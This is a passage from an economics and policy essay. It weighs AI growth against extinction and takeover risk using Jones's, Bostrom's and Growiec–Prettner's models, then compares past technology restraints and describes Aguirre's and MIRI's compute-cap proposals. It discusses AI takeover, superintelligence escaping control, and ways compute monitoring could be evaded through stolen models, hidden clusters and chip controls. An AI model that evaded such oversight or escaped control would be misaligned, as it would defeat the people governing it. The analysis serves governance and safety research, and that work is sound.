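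Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing in the extreme case of infinite consumption, because they imply that almost any risk is worth taking to reach it. The results are also sensitive to the level of risk. In a simpler version of the model, a society chooses how long to run AI, which raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. It should continue only while the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is less than the growth rate. At a risk of 1% a year, people with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. At 2% a year they should never start, because the value of a year of life relative to consumption starts at six, and 2% times six is more than 10%.

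Jones also notes that poorer people should accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, someone with half of average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 10%, and someone with a quarter should accept up to 21%, if their own consumption would grow just as fast. A global limit on AI that suited Americans could therefore be too strict for much of the world.

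### Why longer lives change the answer

AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. If it halved the death rate, life expectancy in Jones's model would double from 100 years to 200, and the highest acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value and directly offset the chance of dying from AI. Faster growth adds little, since the highest acceptable risk would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

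This could be the strongest argument against strict regulation, because regulation could delay cures as well as growth. But it holds only if the cures require the same dangerous AI. If a regulated society could halve its death rate with safer, more specialised systems, the risk worth taking for 10% growth would fall back to 4.3%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives longer lives even more weight. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

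The 97% figure counts only people alive now and treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one today. It also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, a delay is often better, though usually one of less than ten years. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader worried that people would cite the paper to support rushing, despite its qualifications. A reply, apparently by Bostrom, said that the interests of existing people are only one part of a sound moral view.

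Counting future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If Jones gives the distant future almost full weight and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, since every later generation also benefits. That result is partly due to the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones acknowledges that anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

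### Growiec and Prettner's near-zero limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider several ways the future could go. AI able to do all human work might or might not arrive, and might or might not take over the main decisions in society. If it took over, its goals could be harmful from the start, or could turn harmful later without anyone being able to correct them. If such AI exists, the chance of disaster is

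*p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

where *p*₂ is the chance of a takeover, *p*₃ the chance that the AI's goals are harmful from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that good goals later go wrong. If *p*₂ is 50% and the other two are 20%, the chance of disaster is 18%. Ignoring later failures would give only 10%.

They assume that growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, keeping people in charge would prevent explosive growth, which supports part of (b). But people might keep the final say over laws and weapons while leaving factories and laboratories to machines.

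With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner find that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%, much as in Jones's model. With greater risk aversion, equivalent to a γ of 2, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. If the danger rises steadily as people get richer, they should never build the AI.

The one-in-100,000 figure depends on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of average consumption, or almost $2 billion at the consumption Jones assumes. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If Growiec and Prettner had used that value and kept their other assumptions, the highest acceptable risk would have been about 8%. Their result is therefore poor evidence that people should reject even tiny risks, although 8% is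 still below many experts' estimates of the danger.

### When the lost growth is worth it

Whether strict regulation is justified depends on the future it would prevent and any risk it leaves or creates. Suppose unregulated AI would bring 30% growth and halve the death rate, while strict regulation would hold growth to 3%. The next table uses Jones's model with γ = 2 to show how high the risk from unregulated AI would have to be for strict regulation to be better. The last column assumes a 5% chance that regulation fails to prevent extinction or leads to a tyranny just as bad.

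| Medical progress under regulation | Regulation carries no risk | Regulation carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate also halves | 4% | 9% |
| Death rate stays the same | 29% | 32% |

Someone who agrees with Christiano that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would have at least a 50% chance of ending in takeover should favour strict regulation in all four cases, if a takeover would be as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should oppose it in all four. For estimates in between, the answer depends most on whether regulation would also slow medical progress.

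Regulation would also have to reduce the risk more cheaply than other measures could. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger were spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Strict regulation could cost much more. If it held growth to 3% when 5% would have been safe, income would be 32% lower after 20 years. That loss would be worth accepting only if safety research and resilience couldn't reduce the risk enough.

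Developers can't be relied on to make this choice for everyone. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of leading AI companies are probably less averse to risk than most people, and may feel forced to gamble because their rivals will. If a developer had logarithmic utility and the public had a γ of 2, the developer would accept a 20% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while the public should refuse any chance above 4.9%.

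Temporary regulation can be worthwhile. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that success would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. With γ at 2, Jones's model favours launching over never launching. But waiting ten years, with growth and the death rate unchanged in the meantime, would be better than launching now if it cut the risk to below about 5%.

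## Whether the rewards of AI would break the rules, and three earlier restraints

Waiting ten years for safer AI helps only if the rules hold for those ten years, and keeping growth moderate permanently would require them to hold for much longer. Permanent moderation would need a durable regime, meaning a set of rules that keeps working for decades even though people have strong reasons to break it and breaking it gets cheaper. According to (c), limits tight enough to hold AI back may not last that long.

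### The incentive argument

Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could well bring explosive growth, but they take regulation seriously as an obstacle. They describe three forms it could take. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, much as they restrict nuclear power stations. They could ban AI from working unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, which would create an artificial bottleneck. Or courts could interpret copyright so broadly that developers lost much of their training data. For some time, inspectors could detect the largest training runs because they need so much hardware, and a frightening accident might give governments the will to act. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, lists regulation among the strongest reasons to doubt explosive growth, along with slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI.

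Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. AI that could replace most labour might multiply output many times over, so anyone barred from using it would have a strong reason to evade the rules or lobby against them. Governments would also want it for military advantage. Training costs keep falling, so more and more people could build such AI, and inspectors would have to monitor them all. The limits would have to survive these pressures across most of the world for several decades, since a shorter delay would only postpone explosive growth.

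Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Only nine countries have them eighty years after the first test, but similar success with AI would not keep world growth moderate. The United States and China produce more than 40% of world output, so if they grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would grow by about 14% in the first year and faster after that.

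The closest historical case they offer is England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but from the 1780s smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway. Samuel Slater, for instance, memorized how a cotton mill worked, left in 1789 and set one up in Rhode Island. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile, and Parliament repealed them.

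This is good evidence that valuable knowledge leaks across borders, but weaker evidence about limits on AI, because England never tried to restrain the machines at home. It wanted to use them fully while its rivals went without, so its rivals refused to cooperate. A government that limited AI at home and persuaded others to do the same would be trying something England did not.

### How fast the gap would widen

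Cunningham also expects the incentives to evade the rules, or to secede from the country that imposes them, to grow over time and become "incredibly strong". All regulation keeps output somewhat below its potential, but if potential output were growing explosively, the rules would have to restrict output far more than any existing rules do.

To see how quickly this could happen, suppose the rules hold growth to 3% a year while potential output grows at a rate *g*. After *T* years, potential output is [(1 + *g*)/1.03]^*T* times permitted output.

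| Growth of potential output | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 25% a year | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 50% a year | 6.6 | 43 | 1,800 |

If the economy could grow 25% a year, which is still below the explosive threshold, people would have about a seventh of what they could have had after ten years, and about 2% after twenty. The twenty-year gap is a factor of 48, roughly the difference in average income between the United States and the Democratic Republic of the Congo today.

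Small amounts of evasion would also matter increasingly over time. Suppose that 1% of the economy initially evades the rules and grows by 25% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth would pass 10% a year after about twenty years. If only 0.1% evaded them, it would take about 32 years. Each tenfold cut in the initial share delays this by only about twelve years, unless inspectors catch the evaders as they grow. They probably would catch some, since a firm that expands eighty-six-fold in twenty years is hard to overlook.

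But the table overstates the temptation to break the rules at any given moment, because it counts all the growth forgone since the rules began, which a rule-breaker could not recover at once. A country that broke the rules in the twentieth year would still have to build the robots, factories and power stations needed to become 48 times as rich. Starting from its permitted output and growing by 25% a year, it would after five years be 2.6 times as rich as countries still growing by 3%. In those five years, the others could impose sanctions, threaten force or give up the rules themselves.

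How fast that gain grows depends on what the rules forbid. If they limited only the use of AI, developers would keep improving it, and each year a rule-breaker would have better technology. If they also stopped research, potential output would grow much more slowly, because it depends on the technology that exists. Limits on development would be harder to agree on, but the temptation to break them would grow more slowly.

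The gap would also stop widening if AI could do only remote work. Automating that work without robots would raise potential output once, by a factor of about 1.9 on Barnett's pessimistic assumptions, or 2.4 if AI did all cognitive work as productively as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The larger figure is roughly the ratio of average income in the United States to that in Chile. Countries have lived with gaps of that size for generations, often because of their own bad policies, so (c) is much less convincing for AI without robots. But growth would then probably be moderate even without strict regulation, which governments would need mainly to prevent a collapse.

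### Existing rules and the people who want them

Economies already have thousands of rules that could slow AI down, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. In *The Great Inflection?*, the 2023 debate that Cunningham summarised, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much these rules matter. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. If AI could do most or all human tasks, such growth would have a 65% chance according to Besiroglu and a 10–20% chance according to Clancy.

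Clancy points out that builders need planning permission, drug companies need clinical trials, and operators of autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation authorities. Doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He expects governments to adapt such rules to AI eventually, but slowly, through ordinary democratic politics. He expects regulation to prevent explosive growth in combination with scarce materials, slow experiments, missing data and people's preference for human service, each of which would hold back some industries. He does not think regulation alone would be enough.

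Like Caplan's point about building permits, this counts against (b). Clancy leaves future rules on AI itself out of his argument, calling them "a whole can of worms".

Licensing alone would not hold growth back for long. About a fifth of American workers hold a licence. If the law reserved all of their work for people while AI and robots did everything else, output could still rise 25-fold (1/0.2²) under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for tasks that AI never takes over. Growth would average less than 10% a year only if that rise took more than about 34 years.

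Clancy has a better argument about the protected industries. Where nothing obstructs AI, products become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy. Industries whose owners and workers have won legal protection then make up a growing share, so their rules increasingly hold back total output. But Cunningham's argument applies here too, because the larger those industries grow, the more everyone else would gain from opening them up.

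Besiroglu replies that the rewards of AI would be large enough to overturn the kind of rules that have held back nuclear energy, human genetic modification and gene drives (genes that spread through wild populations). He also fears that AI could weaken the people most likely to defend the rules. Workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively, machines could suppress protests, and companies could put their data centres far from cities. The people who profit from AI might then write the regulations. Clancy answers that this argument assumes very powerful AI and then adds a speculative theory about its political effects. If the rules and other bottlenecks kept AI weaker, its owners might never gain that much power. Clancy's reply is fair for a country that regulates early, but it doesn't help if AI companies grow rich and powerful in another country first.

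The incentive argument also largely leaves out people who would lose from breaking the rules. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes several cases of workers resisting automation. American dockworkers went on strike for a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after a dispute of almost five months. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts "a massive fight" once AI visibly changes how people live, but declines to predict who will win.

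Such opposition could last. If nearly all of the gain went to the owners of capital, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, most voters would lose little from strict limits unless the government shared the gains with them. Governments also have a financial reason for caution, because taxes on employment supplied about 67% of US government revenue in 2024, according to Dorrell. But they could protect their revenue without holding AI back by taxing capital or AI companies more heavily.

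Remote work is the hardest kind to protect in this way. An American port can keep its cranes manual without losing much business to Rotterdam, because goods for Americans have to arrive in America. But an accountant's clients can send their books to a firm abroad that uses AI. If a single country banned AI accountants, much of its accounting work would move abroad, unless it also controlled what its citizens could buy over the internet.

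### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest sign that a state can forgo enormous wealth for decades. Its incomes were similar to South Korea's until about the early 1970s. South Korea's central bank now estimates that average income in the South is nearly 30 times that in the North. If output could grow by 25% a year but regulation allowed only 3%, the gap between potential and actual output would become that large in less than 18 years.

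The North Korean government has kept its system through all of this, including a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Its rulers would probably lose power, and perhaps their lives, if the country opened up, and they can keep it closed because they control the borders, the army and most of what people can read or watch. The North Koreans who would gain most from change have no say in the decision. People who make the incentive argument usually miss this because they treat a country as a single decision-maker that receives all the benefits.

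But North Korea restrains only itself. Its poverty has not slowed South Korea's growth, whereas a worldwide limit on AI would have to hold in every country that could break it. The regime also kept pursuing dangerous technology while its people remained desperately poor. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. When the state stopped delivering enough food in the 1990s, people broke its economic rules by trading in illegal markets, many of which officials later tolerated or taxed.

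So a vast gap in income does not force a government to change course. The case gives much less reason to think that a government would give up military power, which advanced AI might also provide. It also shows what a state may have to do to its own people to keep them from a better life, which is what worries opponents of strict control.

### Nuclear power

Several democracies have given up nuclear power without that kind of repression. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, closed its last reactors by 1990 and rejected a revival in 2011. Germany, which got about 22% of its electricity from reactors in 2010, closed the last three in April 2023. When Russia cut Germany's gas supplies in 2022 and prices soared, Germany delayed those closures by only three and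 a half months.

The United States never banned new reactors, but no company began building one there between the late 1970s and 2013. Costs rose steeply, partly because regulators tightened safety requirements, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

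Other countries kept building reactors. France opened more than 50 from the late 1970s to the end of the century, and they supply about two-thirds of its electricity. China had three working reactors in 2000 and nearly 60 by 2025. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, but its total output reached a record in 2024.

Giving up nuclear power cost these countries little compared with the figures in the table above. If electricity generation makes up about 2% of German GDP, as it does in Britain, replacing 22% of it at twice the cost would cost an extra 0.4% of GDP or so. Germany could turn to coal, gas, wind or imports, and Italy has long bought electricity from France, much of it nuclear. Even so, some of the restraints have failed. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors and lifted its ban on new ones thirty years later. Belgium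 passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors and repealed it in 2025.

A reactor takes years to build and is easy to see from space, so every country knew who was building them without having to check in secret. But the Germans who opposed nuclear power could get most of what they wanted even if China kept building reactors. They wanted reactors away from their own towns, and a distant reactor posed much less danger to them.

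### The Biological Weapons Convention

A ban on biological weapons does need other countries to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and almost 190 have joined. It has no inspectors. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the most powerful countries have vetoes there. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought the inspections would miss cheating and expose military and commercial secrets.

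The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty but broke it from the beginning. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no way to inspect the plant. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, about seventeen years after the treaty came into force.

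The Soviet Union took this risk for weapons of doubtful value. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States had given them up in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and partly because germs might let poorer countries match its power. Most countries therefore gave up almost nothing by joining the treaty, yet one of its main sponsors still cheated on such a scale. This suggests that a limit on AI would be hard to maintain if countries could break it in secret, since the rewards would be far larger.

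Still, the treaty survived after the cheating came to light. Most members seem to have kept to it, and no country has openly defended having such weapons. A ban on biological weapons can achieve much of its purpose even if one member cheats, as long as that member doesn't use the weapons. Whether a limit on AI could also work despite cheating depends on its purpose. A secret laboratory cannot make the world economy grow by 30% a year, because that would require power stations, factories and trade that everyone can see. But if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, one successful secret project could cause the disaster the limit was meant to prevent.

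### Editing the human germline

The most recent restraint is on editing the human germline, which means making genetic changes that children would pass on to their own descendants. It has held better than one might expect from the incentive argument, although it is now under pressure. A 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it.

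In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), China changed its law after the announcement, and He has returned to gene-editing research since his release, without government support. The world learned of the births because He wanted recognition for them. An edited child looks like any other, so a clinic that kept quiet might escape detection for years.

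In the United States, the ban rests on roughly a hundred words that Congress has attached to federal spending bills every year for about a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). They prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. If Congress failed to renew them even once, a company could apply to run such a trial. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says the measure has "held a line" and allowed time for debate.

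Several companies now want to make gene-edited babies. Undark reports that three start-ups were exploring embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one founder, Cathy Tie, started another, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Making such babies was still illegal as of September 2026.

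Undark also describes how companies might go abroad. Preventive, another of the start-ups, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, a biologist who runs another company, told a meeting in California that a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy abroad in 12 to 24 months. Cunningham expects the same kind of escape from limits on AI.

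Scientific bodies have responded by asking for more time. In November 2025 three gene-therapy organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called for a temporary moratorium after researchers at Columbia University reported progress with base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against any use of embryo editing for at least ten years because few patients need it, nobody has shown that it is safe, and the ethical questions remain open.

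The restraint probably succeeded in large part because few couples need embryo editing. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only if every embryo was certain to inherit the disease. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 such disorders combined, fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States meet that condition. India may have up to 200 couples in this position for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands for sickle cell disease, but that is still a small market.

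Editing is also risky for the customer. It often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before starting a pregnancy, so parents can't know beforehand whether the edit worked in every cell. A ban on editing therefore partly forbids what most parents would refuse anyway.

This would change if editing could make children healthier or more intelligent than other children. Berry told the same meeting that enhancement is the only real use for the technology. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing. If it could, Hurlbut expects many parents would use it reluctantly, because other parents were doing so. Companies could face the same pressure to replace their staff with AI. The ban on germline editing has lasted so far without facing that kind of competition.

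### How AI compares

The three restraints differ in how much people give up by complying, what alternatives they have, how easily others can spot a violation, and how many people could commit one. The table compares them with a limit on AI that can do any remote job.

| Restraint | Cost of abstaining | Visibility of violations | Who could break it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Well under 1% of GDP | Obvious | Any country that can buy or build a reactor | Coal, gas, wind, solar, imports |
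| Biological weapons | Low for most countries | Low | Dozens of countries, perhaps small groups | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Germline editing | Very low, unless enhancement works | Low if the clinic keeps quiet | Skilled teams with a fertility clinic | Embryo testing, donors, adoption |
| AI that can do any remote job | About half of potential output, and far more with robots | High for large training runs, lower for use | Few developers, but many users of a copied model | Human workers, weaker AI |

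AI differs from the three earlier cases most in how much a country would lose by refusing it. If AI could nearly double output, a country that refused it would give up about 47% of what it could produce, roughly a hundred times the estimated cost to Germany of closing its reactors. None of the three restraints involved a cost close to that. Their success is therefore poor evidence that a strict limit on AI would last, though it doesn't show that the limit would fail.

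AI is easier to hide than reactors but harder to hide than germs. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Once a model exists, someone with a stolen copy can run it on far less hardware than training required, and its work may look just like a person's. A firm that secretly used AI to write its contracts could say its lawyers had written them. Robots would be easier to spot, because inspectors could count them in factories and on building sites.

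For now, only a few companies can train the best models, which makes AI easier to control than germline editing. An inspector could learn most of what matters by visiting those companies. Falling costs will let more developers train such models, and a single theft could give a model to people who could never have trained it.

AI has partial substitutes. People can keep doing the work themselves, though at a much higher cost. A government could also allow weaker or more specialised systems, such as ones that design drugs or check tax returns. The more these systems could do, the less a country would lose by refusing the most dangerous ones, and the easier a limit would be to keep. But if specialised systems together did nearly every remote task, the limit would still restrict what people build but would no longer hold output down by much. It could then prevent a collapse without keeping growth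 moderate.

AI also already has an industry whose investors, employees and customers would all lose something under strict limits, whereas germline editing has no paying customers to protest against a ban. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist whom Undark interviewed, describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to govern when people know least about its effects and hardest once they depend on it. More people come to depend on AI every year that governments wait.

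The limit could last longer than these comparisons suggest because of the danger that justifies it. The gap between potential and permitted output measures only the reward for breaking the rules, and a government that feared extinction would also weigh the risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2, people should accept a risk of extinction of at most 7.1%, even for infinite consumption. A government that agreed, and thought uncontrolled AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, would have no reason to break the rules for the sake of growth, whether the gap was sevenfold or a thousandfold. The prospect of longer lives or a lower estimate of the danger could change its mind, and governments are unlikely to agree on how large the danger is.

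Fear would also stop keeping governments within the limit once they suspected each other of cheating. Germany got most of what it wanted by closing its own reactors, regardless of how many China built. But a country that gives up advanced AI to avoid extinction is not protected if another country builds it anyway, so it may decide to build it first.

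## A cap on computing power and how long it could last

The most detailed plans for strict regulation try to prevent such a race by limiting how much computing power anyone can put into an AI system. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed a worldwide cap on both training and running AI. Eight months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty with a training limit a thousand times lower. Under either plan, governments could check each other's chips instead of having to trust their rivals. But developers need less computing power each year to build an equally capable system, so a fixed cap weakens over time.

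### Aguirre's cap

Aguirre wants to rule out superintelligence but keep AI that people can use as a tool. Under his proposal, nobody could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a system, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP a second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips runs at about 10^20 FLOP a second and would take roughly four months to reach the training limit.

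No developer had trained a model that large when Aguirre wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the computing power used to train leading models growing fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the cap by mid-2027 at the latest.

The cap also counts indirect computing. If a small model learned from a larger model's answers, the computing used to train the larger model counts towards the small one's total. Developers therefore couldn't evade the cap by building a giant model and passing its skills on to a small one.

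Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the cap:

1. The US government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. It warns other countries that it may lift this pause if they don't follow.
2. Within about a year, developers register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers add controls to their hardware. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100s, then needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
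3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips sign an agreement and create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Members restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. It can lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

The permission system relies on a secret key that each chip holds and uses to sign messages. A licence covers a fixed amount of computing, and the chip stops when that runs out. Countries could require signatures from several governors, so that none could approve a large job alone. The signed messages also help locate the chip, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

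Aguirre concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. If developers needed less than 10^27 FLOP to build AI that can do any remote job, the cap would not stop them. For such systems he relies on liability and licensing. If an AI combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, its developer would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Ordinary rules would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow or unable to act without a person, and to any the developer could show to be safe.

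The appendices to Keep the Future Human add that developers would need a government's approval before training an AI with all three properties. Before releasing it, they would have to show that the risk was acceptably low and that nobody could remove its off switch. AI that can do any remote job would have all three properties, so its effect on growth would depend largely on what regulators accepted as proof of safety. Liability would be a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Aguirre sees liability mainly as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they set up a regulator.

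### Why computing power

Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, which is the kind of physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks. Anyone can copy software and send it abroad, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the processors need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories.

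Scher and colleagues also think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Regulators can calculate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, but they learn what a model can do only after it is trained. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as a main reason for limiting computing, though it describes computing as only a rough guide to capability. A model with better data or algorithms can outperform one trained with more computing.

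The comparison with uranium works for training a model but not for running one. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who estimated the gains from automating remote work) notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. A cap therefore has to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Once one exists, its owner can't reliably prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

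### MIRI's draft treaty

| | Aguirre's proposal | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Runs that developers must report | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Clusters under special monitoring | About 1,000 H100s or more | More than 16 H100s |
| Running existing models | Up to 10^20 FLOP a second per system | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Research on better algorithms | Allowed | Largely banned for general-purpose AI |
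| Who can change the limits | International agency, with its members' agreement | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

A training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million and uses less computing than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using older models that exceeded the limit, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the reporting threshold in a week but would take two years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use until algorithms improved.

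Countries would have to place all larger clusters in declared sites within 120 days. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run.

Inspectors could tell training from ordinary use partly by how much data the chips exchange, because training a large model requires far more than running one. Slow connections between chips would therefore let owners run models but not train them. Inspectors could also measure power use and heat, install cameras, and rerun some of the declared computing jobs to check the owner's descriptions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites.

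Aguirre thinks today's chips have the hardware for a first version of remote control, and points out that phone makers can already lock stolen phones. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around the controls on current chips. They cite an estimate that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and want inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems right, because these controls would have to withstand a government that could take the chip apart, rather than just a phone thief.

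They also want to find the chips that people already own. Epoch AI reports that sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, today's chips will make up only about 16% of the total in two years. But the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, and a small share could still be enough to train a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore allows members to pressure outsiders, starting with sanctions. Peter Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force.

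### Would a cap keep growth moderate?

Neither training limit would restrain growth much if governments adopted it after AI could already do any remote job, because firms could keep running the models they had. Aguirre's speed limit applies to each system, not to the whole economy, so a company could run many separate systems at the limit. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, each of those systems could do the work of about 100,000 people.

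A less prominent clause in the draft treaty, which lets the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, could affect growth much more. Scher and colleagues include it so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the treaty and quickly build superintelligence. But the explosive growth in Cunningham's thought experiment and in GATE also requires more and more chips. If the supply of chips grew by only 5% a year and algorithms stopped improving, the AI workforce could not grow much faster than that. Such a cap would be strict regulation in the sense of (b), whereas a limit on training alone might prevent superintelligence and still allow a boom.

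### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous system now needs *X* times as much computing as the cap allows, and that better algorithms and data divide this need by *k* every year. After *T* years, the need is *X*/*k*^*T* times the cap. The cap stops working when this equals 1, which happens after

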